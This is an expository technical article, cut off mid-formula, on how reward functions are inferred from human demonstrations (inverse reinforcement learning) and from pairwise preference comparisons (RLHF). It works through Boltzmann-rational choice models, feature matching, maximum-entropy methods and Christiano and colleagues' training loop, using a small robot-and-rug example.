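# Reward Learning from Demonstrations and from Preference Comparisons: Sample Efficiency, Assumptions and Robustness

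## Reward learning and the model of human choice its methods share

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do or say. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of a machine's behaviour. Engineers then train the machine to maximise the total of these numbers.

The evidence comes mostly from demonstrations and comparisons. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, which gives the learner a record of good behaviour. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. Learning a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means fitting a reward function to human judgements, usually comparisons, and training a machine on the result. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement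 Learning from Human Feedback*, credit RLHF with a decisive role in directing large language models towards human objectives.

### States, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. At every step the world is in some state s (where a robot stands, say), the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The reward function r assigns the number r(s, a) to that step. A trajectory τ is one complete course of behaviour, a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it:

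R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Reward learning starts from evidence about good behaviour and infers a reward function that would account for it.

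An engineer could leave out the reward and train the machine to copy the person's actions, which is called behavioural cloning. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains that small departures from the demonstrated behaviour carry the machine into situations unlike those in its training data, where its errors compound. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) its first formal statement in 2000, held that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). For example, a preference for keeping off the rug still applies after the furniture has been moved and a memorised path no longer works.

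### Why not write the reward by hand

Experts are not good at writing reward functions by hand. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They also asked 30 experts to write a reward function for a simulated creature in a tiny grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The creature was to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. For 53% of the experts, the best policy under their reward differed significantly from what they intended. This was partly because they scored each state and action by how good it looked on its own, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards. For example, if a creature that is hungry but not thirsty earns as much per step as a fed one, the best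 policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking.

Language models now do much of this trial and error. They write reward code, a training run produces a policy from it, and the models revise the code based on the results. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), rewards made this way typically far surpass human-written ones, but the resulting behaviour can still be wrong. Of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the study's two raters, a small panel, judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies earned comparable amounts by hopping while facing backwards on the walking task and rocking in place on the crawling task. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well but at one point applied more than 3 kilonewtons to the patient's arm. *RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid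 that was supposed to push a package smoothly but kicked or threw it instead, both under human-written rewards and under those from an earlier language-model method. Better search helps only as far as its target is right, and the target in these benchmarks was itself a hand-written reward.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a designer's reward function should be treated as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. Suppose a designer has only considered places without lava. In those places, a reward that penalises lava produces the same behaviour as one that omits it, so the designer's choice of the second is no evidence that lava is harmless. If even a written reward is only evidence, we have reason to look for other evidence, some of which is easier to give. Zhang and colleagues compare the person giving feedback to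 a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful feedback on a performance.

### Choice sets, groundings and the Boltzmann formula

To use such evidence, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on the reward they have in mind. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one model covers most kinds of evidence in the literature. It treats whatever the person does as a choice made approximately in line with the reward. Besides the reward, the model has a choice set C, which contains the options the learner believes the person was choosing among, and a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. The grounding function is needed because a reward function can score a robot's behaviour but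 not a sentence or a button press.

The off switch shows why both ingredients are necessary. A person watching a robot can press the off button or do nothing. Pressing the button grounds to the trajectory in which the robot moves as it has so far and then stands still, while doing nothing grounds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. A press therefore expresses a preference for the first trajectory over the second. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" grounds to a distribution over trajectories, which Jeon and colleagues assume is uniform over those that keep off the rug.

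The person then picks option c with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If ψ(c) is a distribution, its expected return takes the place of R(ψ(c)). A person who chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For two options whose returns differ by 1, the better one wins half the time at β = 0, 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. Only the product of β and the return enters the formula, so doubling every reward and halving β changes nothing that an observer could see. Researchers therefore fix one of the two by convention.

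Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the learner knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best available return by ε on average. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the learner should use the distribution p that maximises −Σ p(c) log p(c), subject to the probabilities summing to 1 and the expected return equalling the maximum minus ε. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives log p(c) = β R(ψ(c)) + constant, where β is the multiplier on the return constraint, and exponentiating gives the formula. A larger ε means a smaller β. As ε goes to zero, β goes to infinity, and β = 0 corresponds to picking at random. The formula therefore assumes as little as possible about the person beyond their average shortfall. The derivation does not show that real people's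 mistakes lack a pattern, and the formula does not fit someone who overlooks the same good option every time.

Many IRL methods apply the same idea one action at a time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a version in which the person in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q\*(s, a)), where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return of taking a and then acting optimally. Skalse and Abate count this among three standard behavioural models. The second assumes that the person acts optimally. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that the person maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness, which favours plans that still work after a mistake. For example, a traveller might take a slow direct train over a faster route with connections to miss.

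A Boltzmann model of choice can give different probabilities depending on whether the person chooses among single actions or whole trajectories. Suppose the left branch of a fork offers one route to the goal, the right branch offers a hundred, and all 101 routes are equally good. The per-action model gives the left branch a probability of 1/2, while the trajectory model gives it 1/101.

### Demonstrations and comparisons as choices

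A comparison fits the framework with no work at all. The choice set holds the two trajectories on show, the grounding leaves them as they are, and the formula reduces to

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as the prevalent way to learn from pairwise choices. The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two returns.

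A demonstration has the same form, but the choice set is far larger. The learner assumes that the person could have produced any trajectory and chose this one, so the sum in the denominator runs over all possible trajectories. On a grid with four moves available at each of twenty steps, there are already about a trillion action sequences, and a good part of the research on IRL algorithms is about approximating that sum.

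Jeon and colleagues see a trade-off in leaving the choice set unlisted. The person can search through more options than anyone could display, and the learner benefits from that search. But the learner has to guess what the set contained, and a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward. In a comparison, the learner knows the set because it chose the two options.

From the probability of a choice to a belief about the reward is one application of Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior P(r) over reward functions and multiplies it by the probability that a person with reward r would have made the observed choice:

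P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) P(r).

If the choices are independent given the reward, each further choice adds another factor to the product. The choices can be of different kinds, so a learner can combine three demonstrations with forty comparisons in the same product, where each factor has its own choice set and β.

### The limit of a person who makes no mistakes

As β grows, the probability of any option short of the best shrinks to zero. A choice then works as a set of inequalities on the reward:

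R(ψ(c)) ≥ R(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in C.

A comparison yields one inequality, while a demonstration yields one for every other trajectory the person could have produced. The reward functions that satisfy all the inequalities so far make up the feasible set.

The inequalities are easiest to picture when the reward is linear in features, which are measurable properties of behaviour, such as whether the robot reaches its goal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also makes this common assumption. Each trajectory τ has a feature vector Φ(τ), the reward function is a vector of weights w, and the return is R(τ) = w · Φ(τ). A preference for τ₁ over τ₂ then means w · (Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂)) ≥ 0. This inequality divides the space of weights with a flat boundary and excludes the weights that violate it from the feasible set.

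Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a grid world that contains a rug. The reward depends on whether the robot goes on the rug, whether it gets the rug dirty and whether it reaches the goal. In the comparison, a person chooses between two paths, only one of which crosses the rug. The answer removes every reward under which crossing the rug is good, but gives no information about the goal, since both paths reach it. A demonstration of the path that avoids the rug removes those rewards and the ones that favour dirt. It also removes rewards under which reaching the goal is bad, because some of the paths the person passed over never reach it.

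### A robot, a room and a rug

We can do exact calculations with a smaller version of that room. A robot has to cross the room to reach a goal, and there is a rug in the way. The only features that matter are whether the robot reaches the goal and whether it crosses the rug. Four trajectories are possible.

| Trajectory | What the robot does | Reaches goal | Crosses rug | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
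| A | Goes round the rug to the goal | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | Cuts across the rug to the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Keeps off the rug, never arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Crosses the rug, never arrives | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The true weights are (2, −1), so reaching the goal adds 2 to the reward and crossing the rug subtracts 1, with no discounting. The person prefers that the robot avoid the rug, but would rather it cross the rug than never reach the goal. The learner knows each trajectory's features and must infer the weights. All four trajectories start in the same state, so a demonstrator could have produced any of them, and a comparison can use any of the six possible pairs. The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

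### Three questions about any kind of evidence

Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward function. Different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour, or to the same answers to preference comparisons, and then no amount of that data will distinguish them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares data sources by which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged.

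Sample efficiency, by contrast, is how good the learned reward, or the policy trained on it, is after a given number of queries or a given amount of the person's time. A kind of evidence can do well on one count and poorly on the other. In a small simulated environment, Larian and colleagues found that five demonstrations left a smaller feasible set than five comparisons did, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smaller set.

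Both questions assume that the behavioural model describes people correctly. Skalse and Abate point to observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. They expect every realistic model to have some misspecification, a mismatch between how people produce the evidence and how the learner assumes they produce it. It therefore matters in practice how much damage a given mismatch does. Jeon and colleagues, who proposed the common framework, warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

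## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Suppose the person in the room demonstrates trajectory A, which goes round the rug to the goal, and the learner assumes that the person never makes mistakes. Then A must have at least as high a return as each of the other three trajectories. Comparing A with B gives w_rug ≤ 0, and comparing it with C gives w_goal ≥ 0. The comparison with D follows from these two, so it adds no information. One demonstration therefore rules out three quarters of the possible directions of the weight vector.

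The true weights (2, −1) lie in that quarter, but so do (1, −2), under which the person would rather the robot never arrive than cross the rug. The weights (0, 0), under which all four trajectories are equally good, also satisfy the inequalities. IRL methods differ mainly in how they choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations and how they treat a demonstrator's mistakes.

### Rewards that make the demonstrator optimal

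Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a world with finitely many states and a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. Row i of the matrix Pₐ holds the probabilities of moving from state i to each state under action a, and P₁ is the matrix for the expert's action. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when

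(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) · V ≥ 0 for every state i and every other action a, where V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R.

The vector V lists the expected return from each state if the expert continues from there. The inequality therefore means that the expert's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. If the reward is zero everywhere, V is zero and every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. This is true whatever the expert does, so no number of demonstrations can rule out the zero reward. Any other constant reward satisfies the inequalities for the same reason.

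Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards that separate the expert's action from the next best one as widely as possible. Their linear program maximises

Σᵢ minₐ (P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) · V − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and a cap on the size of each reward. The λ term favours rewards that are zero in most states. Komanduru and Honorio instead require every gap to be at least 1 and take the smallest reward that manages it, which excludes the zero reward outright. This only works if some reward makes the expert's action strictly better than every alternative in every state. No such reward exists for an expert who chooses to go to X over Y from one state and to Y over X from another, since X and Y cannot each be worth more than the other.

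Imperfect demonstrators cause similar problems for a learner that assumes no mistakes. With the true weights and β = 1, the person in the room demonstrates A with probability e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.64, B with probability 0.24, C with 0.09 and D with 0.03. D is optimal only if w_goal ≤ 0 and w_rug ≥ 0, and the only weights that make both A and D optimal are (0, 0). If the person demonstrates both, the learner concludes that the person does not care about anything in the room.

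Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the whole feasible set when the task has a fixed number of steps and the reward may depend on the step h, the state and the action. A reward is feasible if and only if it has the form

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − A_h(s, a) · 1[the expert never takes a in s],

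where V_h is any function of the state (zero after the last step), s′ is the next state, and A_h is any non-negative penalty. To build a feasible reward, then, we can assign values to the states as we please, pay each of the expert's actions the expected drop in value from one step to the next, and pay the same or less for the actions the expert avoids. Setting V and A to zero gives the zero reward again. Metelli and colleagues propose estimating the entire set and postponing the choice of a single reward.

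### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to act well without settling which reward is right. They assume that the reward is linear in known features φ(s) and define the feature expectations of a policy π as

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + …].

The expected return of π is then w · μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, then for every weight vector of length at most 1

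|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

So the learner does almost exactly as well as the expert under the true weights, whatever they are.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. At each step, it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, trains a policy optimal for those weights and adds it to the collection. When the margin falls below ε, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. In the room example, suppose the expert always demonstrates A, with features (1, 0), and the first policy produces D, with features (0, 1). The weights that separate the two most widely point in the direction (1, −1). The best policy for those weights is A, which matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops. But (1, −1) gives B and C the same return, so it is still unknown whether the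 person would accept a dirty rug to reach the goal.

Abbeel and Ng state that the method need not recover the reward. They tested it on a simulated motorway, using two minutes of demonstrated driving in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. They ran 30 iterations per style and picked a policy by inspection, and the chosen policy reproduced the style each time. The learned reward weights also mostly made sense, although the theory does not guarantee this. For example, collisions had a positive weight in the style that sought them.

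### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep every candidate reward and assign each a probability. They apply Bayes' rule with the per-action Boltzmann model, so each action the expert takes raises the probability of the rewards under which that action was most likely.

In the room example, suppose the learner treats the whole trajectory as one choice and considers only the four weight vectors (±2, ±1), each equally likely at first. After one demonstration of A, the true weights (2, −1) have a probability of 64%. The weights (2, 1), under which crossing the rug is good, still have 24%, and the other two share the rest. A second demonstration of A raises the probability of the true weights to 86%. Each demonstration of A now also counts against the zero reward relative to the true weights, because A has a probability of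 only 25% under the zero reward.

The prior P(r) can encode knowledge about the task. For example, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplace prior when most states have negligible rewards. With that prior and a fully known, optimal expert policy, the most probable reward is the one Ng and Russell's program returns. To decide how to act, though, they recommend using the posterior mean. A fixed policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so its average over the posterior equals its expected return under the mean reward. Planning with the mean reward therefore minimises the learner's expected loss.

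In their experiments on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states and deliberately imperfect demonstrators, this gave substantially better rewards and policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The drawback is computing time, because checking each candidate reward requires solving a planning problem. Their sampler reduces this time by making small changes to the reward and updating the previous policy instead of planning from scratch. Even so, Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had only demonstrated Bayesian IRL in fairly simple environments.

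### Maximum entropy and its gradient

Feature matching leaves a choice open, because many distributions over trajectories have the same average features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the highest entropy, which shows no preference among trajectories beyond what the features require. When actions have certain outcomes, this is the Boltzmann model over whole trajectories, with β absorbed into the weights:

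P(τ | w) = exp(w · Φ(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · Φ(τ)) over all trajectories.

The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If Φ̄ is the average feature vector of the demonstrations, the average log-probability is

L(w) = w · Φ̄ − log Z(w).

The first term has gradient Φ̄. For the second, differentiating the sum inside the logarithm gives

∇ log Z(w) = (1 / Z(w)) Σ Φ(τ) exp(w · Φ(τ)) = Σ P(τ | w) Φ(τ),

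which is the average feature vector that the model predicts. The gradient of L is therefore the observed feature counts minus the expected ones:

∇L(w) = Φ̄ − E_w[Φ].

If the demonstrations contain more of a feature on average than the model predicts, training increases that feature's weight. At the maximum likelihood, the two averages are equal for every feature, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also applies.

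Suppose the person in the room gives 100 demonstrations in the expected proportions: 64 of A, 24 of B, 9 of C and 3 of D. The robot reaches the goal in 88 of them and crosses the rug in 27. With both weights at zero, the model predicts 50 of each, so the first gradient is (0.38, −0.23). Gradient ascent ends at w_goal = log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 1.99 and w_rug = log(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −0.99, very close to the true weights. The person missed the goal 12 times but crossed the rug 27 times, so the goal must matter more to them. One perfect demonstration could not have shown this. The inference relies on the person's mistakes following the Boltzmann formula. If all 100 demonstrations had been A, the gradient would never reach zero and the weights would grow without limit, unless a prior or a penalty constrained them.

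### The sum over all trajectories

Z(w) and the expected features both run over every trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the task. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards, as one does when planning. Every state starts with Z_s = 1. The algorithm then repeatedly computes, for each action a in state s,

Z_{s,a} = exp(w · φ(s)) Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z_{s′}, and Z_s = Σ Z_{s,a} over the actions.

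The ratio Z_{s,a} / Z_s is the probability of taking a in s. A forward pass from the starting state uses these probabilities to find how often the model visits each state, and summing the states' features, weighted by these frequencies, gives E_w[Φ]. On a grid of 100 cells with four moves and twenty steps, the backward pass needs 100 × 4 × 20 = 8,000 updates instead of a sum with a trillion terms. The learner must repeat both passes after every change to the weights.

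Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with more than 300,000 segments. To save time, they summed over a smaller class of reasonably good routes instead of all routes. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 77.3% for the per-action Boltzmann model, 75.3% for a maximum-margin method, and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The 1.5-point gap between the top two methods is small but statistically significant, and it supports modelling whole routes rather than individual actions, at least for taxi drivers who know the city.

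The passes need a list of states and a model of the environment, but the states of a robot arm with continuous joint angles can't be listed. Gleave and Toyer describe two approximations that have scaled to simulated robots of this kind. Guided cost learning samples trajectories from a policy q and estimates Z(w) as the average of exp(R(τ)) / q(τ), where dividing by q(τ) corrects for how often the policy produces each trajectory. The estimate is poor if q rarely produces the trajectories with high returns, so the policy has to improve along with the reward. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrated behaviour from the policy's behaviour, and recovers the reward from the classifier.

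### When actions have random outcomes

The 2008 formula is flawed when outcomes are random, because it scores whole trajectories and so attributes good luck partly to the person. Suppose one action returns 10 or 0 with equal probability, and another returns 6 for certain. The backward pass scores the gamble at log(½e¹⁰ + ½e⁰) ≈ 9.3, so the model predicts that the person will gamble, although the gamble's average return is 5. Gleave and Toyer trace this to the entropy of whole trajectories, which also counts the environment's randomness and so favors actions with uncertain consequences.

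Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed it by counting only the entropy of each action given what the person has seen so far. In the backward pass, the average over outcomes then moves outside the logarithm:

log Z_{s,a} = w · φ(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) log Z_{s′}.

The gamble now scores 5 and the certain outcome 6. The gradient is still the observed features minus the expected features. The two methods are equivalent when every action's outcome is certain.

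### Which reward to act on

Most of these methods pass a single reward to a planner. The choice of reward often matters little if the robot stays in the environment of the demonstrations, but in a new environment two rewards from the same feasible set can lead to opposite behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing approaches into three groups. The first picks any reward in the set, with no guarantee that it is the right one. The second chooses the policy whose worst loss over the set is smallest, which is hard to compute and can be too conservative. The third consists of Bayesian methods, which minimise the average loss.

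Averaging over rewards requires weights, and weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally favours some expert policies over others before any demonstration is seen. Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the values and advantages that a reward produces, which gives every policy of interest the same volume of rewards. (The advantage of an action is how much better it is than following the policy.) The average of the feasible rewards, or centroid, then has a simple formula. In the states an optimal expert visits, it is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action. For a maximum-causal-entropy expert, it is log π_E(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action.

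These rewards record little more than what the expert did. When Lazzati and Metelli moved an agent to a grid where the arrow actions worked in reverse, planning with the centroid led it to repeat the expert's actions, much as a policy trained to imitate the expert directly would. This result counts against the idea that rewards transfer to new settings on their own. If the learner assumes nothing about which aspects of the world matter, averaging over all the rewards that fit the demonstrations leads it to copy the expert. In the room, the learner could do better because it knew from the start that only the goal and the rug matter.

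### What the learner has to assume

Every method above needs a person who can perform the task, at least roughly. The probabilistic methods allow mistakes, but good behaviour still has to be more common than bad. Someone who cannot steer the robot past the furniture will keep producing C, and the learner will infer a low reward for reaching the goal.

Inferring the reward also requires knowing how the person plans. Ramachandran and Amir assume an expert who tries to maximise total reward and whose policy stays fixed, which excludes someone who is still exploring or learning. Skalse and Abate note that most work also assumes the person is risk-neutral and discounts the future at a constant rate, and that neither assumption describes people well.

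A third assumption is that the learner has correct information about which options were available to the person. Suppose a chair blocks A, the path round the rug, so the person demonstrates B, which crosses it. If the learner's model omits the chair, the learner treats A as an option the person rejected and infers that crossing the rug is good.

Finally, the learner must know or estimate how the environment responds to actions, and a small error in that estimate can reverse the preference it infers. Metelli and colleagues construct a case of this kind for rewards that depend only on the state. In such a case, an expert chooses between two actions. The first leads to state A 51% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and both otherwise lead to state B. An expert who picks the first action evidently prefers A, but a learner that estimates the 51% as 49% will infer a preference for B.

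Methods with hand-picked features also assume that the features cover what the person cares about. But Abbeel and Ng show that if a linear reward in those features differs from the true one by only a small amount in every state, the loss in performance is proportionally small.

### Copying actions or learning a reward

Behavioural cloning makes almost none of these assumptions. It needs no model of the environment or theory of how the person plans, and it does not require solving a planning problem every time the reward changes. If the machine will work in the same environment and the demonstrations cover the situations it will meet, copying is the less demanding choice, and inferring a reward adds sources of error.

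Inferring a reward is worth the extra work when the reward is simpler than the behaviour it explains. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 regions with one reward each. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while a learner that copied the expert's action in cells the demonstrations had visited and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. The comparison favours IRL somewhat, because their method used a planner that was given a model of the grid's dynamics.

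A learned reward can also help the learner do better than a clumsy demonstrator, whereas copying the demonstrations exactly would reproduce their noise. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey generated five noisy demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. The controller optimized for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better.

Skalse and Abate point out that imitation does not require the inferred preferences to be the person's real ones, provided that they help to reproduce the behaviour. Whether they are real matters a great deal when the aim is to understand what someone wants, or when a robot must act in a changed environment. If the rug now fills the whole width of the room, the robot can no longer follow A and must choose between B and C. Half of the weight directions that fit a single perfect demonstration of A give crossing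 the higher return, and the other half give staying put the higher return. The weights learned from the 100 imperfect demonstrations give crossing a return about one unit higher, and crossing is what the person would want. Another way to settle such choices is to combine demonstrations from several environments, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch do in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Here, one demonstration in the altered room would be enough if the person made no mistakes.

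## Inferring a reward from pairwise comparisons

A single comparison can show whether the person would rather the robot cross the rug or never arrive, which one perfect demonstration of A did not reveal. The learner shows the person B and C and asks which is better. If the person picks B and makes no mistakes, then w_goal + w_rug ≥ 0.

Suppose the learner asks the person to compare paths A and B, whose returns are 2 and 1. The person picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Both paths reach the goal, so the goal weight cancels out of the difference in returns, and a noiseless choice of A implies only that w_rug ≤ 0. That excludes half of the weight directions, whereas a demonstration of A excludes three quarters.

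If the learner allows for mistakes and starts with the four weight vectors (±2, ±1) equally likely, the answer raises the probability of the true weights, (2, −1), from 25% to 37%. It also raises the probability of (−2, −1) to 37%, because the question had nothing to do with the goal. A second answer, preferring A to C, raises the probability of the true weights to 64%, the same as after one demonstration of A.

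### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this kind of question up to neural networks and tasks with no hand-picked features. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. A policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the reward that the current reward model predicts.
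2. The system cuts pairs of short clips from the policy's trajectories and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model, itself a neural network, to all the answers so far.

The policy starts out random, so the first clips show aimless movement. Later clips come from a better policy, and comparing them requires finer distinctions. The reward keeps changing while the policy trains on it, so Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that can handle a changing reward.

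The judge can be a model instead of a person. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) runs much the same loop on a simulated robot arm, but a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, chooses between the scenes.

### The loss and its gradient

The reward model's training loss is the negative log-probability of the answers under the Bradley-Terry model:

loss(r) = −Σ [μ log P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) + (1 − μ) log P(τ₂ preferred to τ₁)].

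Here μ is 1 if the person picked τ₁, 0 if they picked τ₂ and ½ if they called the two equal. The sum excludes pairs that the person declined to compare.

Suppose the reward is linear and the person preferred τ₊ to τ₋. Write d = Φ(τ₊) − Φ(τ₋) for the difference in features and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The pair's loss is −log σ(w · d). The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so the gradient is

∇loss = −(1 − p) d, where p = σ(w · d).

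Here p is the probability that the model gave to the person's answer before the update. Training increases the weights of features that the preferred trajectory has more of, and the step is larger when the answer was less expected. The factor 1 − p is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a pair that the model already predicts changes the weights very little. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

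If the person answers the question about A and B 100 times and picks A 73 times, training converges when the model's predicted probability of A is 73%, at w_rug = −log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ −0.99. The gradient for w_goal is zero, so that weight stays at its initial value. Another 100 answers about A and C, with 88 for A, would give w_goal ≈ 1.99.

Surprising answers have the most influence on the fitted reward, and some of them are mistakes. If the model gave an answer a probability of 1%, the gradient from that answer is scaled by a factor of 0.99. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from p to 0.05 + 0.9p and lowers the factor for the same answer from 0.99 to about 0.15.

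Adding the same constant to every trajectory's return doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the learner must choose the zero point by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) set the reward of one arbitrary trajectory to zero.

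### What a few hundred comparisons achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games whose scores they hid from the learner. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as error-free answers computed from the true reward, depending on the task. On a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than the error-free ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

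The Atari games needed about 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results varied. In the driving game Enduro, the contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the policy outperformed one trained on the game's own score with a comparable algorithm. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks are not reliable.

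They also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. At the time, labelling 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost roughly $25.

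Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave more consistent comparisons than numerical scores. To test this choice, they also trained reward models on the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than these exact scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied widely. On Atari, where they had clipped the rewards, neither was consistently better.

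### Clips or whole trajectories

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips lasting one to two seconds, whereas earlier researchers had asked them to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time.

Comparing whole trajectories gives the person more context but makes it harder to tell which part decided their answer. If the person prefers A to D, the reason could be the goal, the rug or both. Comparing clips of only the first half of each path, before either could reach the goal, would isolate the effect of the rug. Kaufmann and colleagues call this a credit assignment problem and note that asking people to judge single steps would mostly solve it but is tedious for them.

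In the robot experiments, longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and for longer clips their evaluation time grew in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clip length at which this proportional growth held. Comparing single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result.

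### Rankings of several items

A person can also rank K trajectories from best to worst. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of Boltzmann-rational choices: the person picks the best of all K, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_K is

P(τ₁, …, τ_K) = Π exp(R(τᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(τⱼ)),

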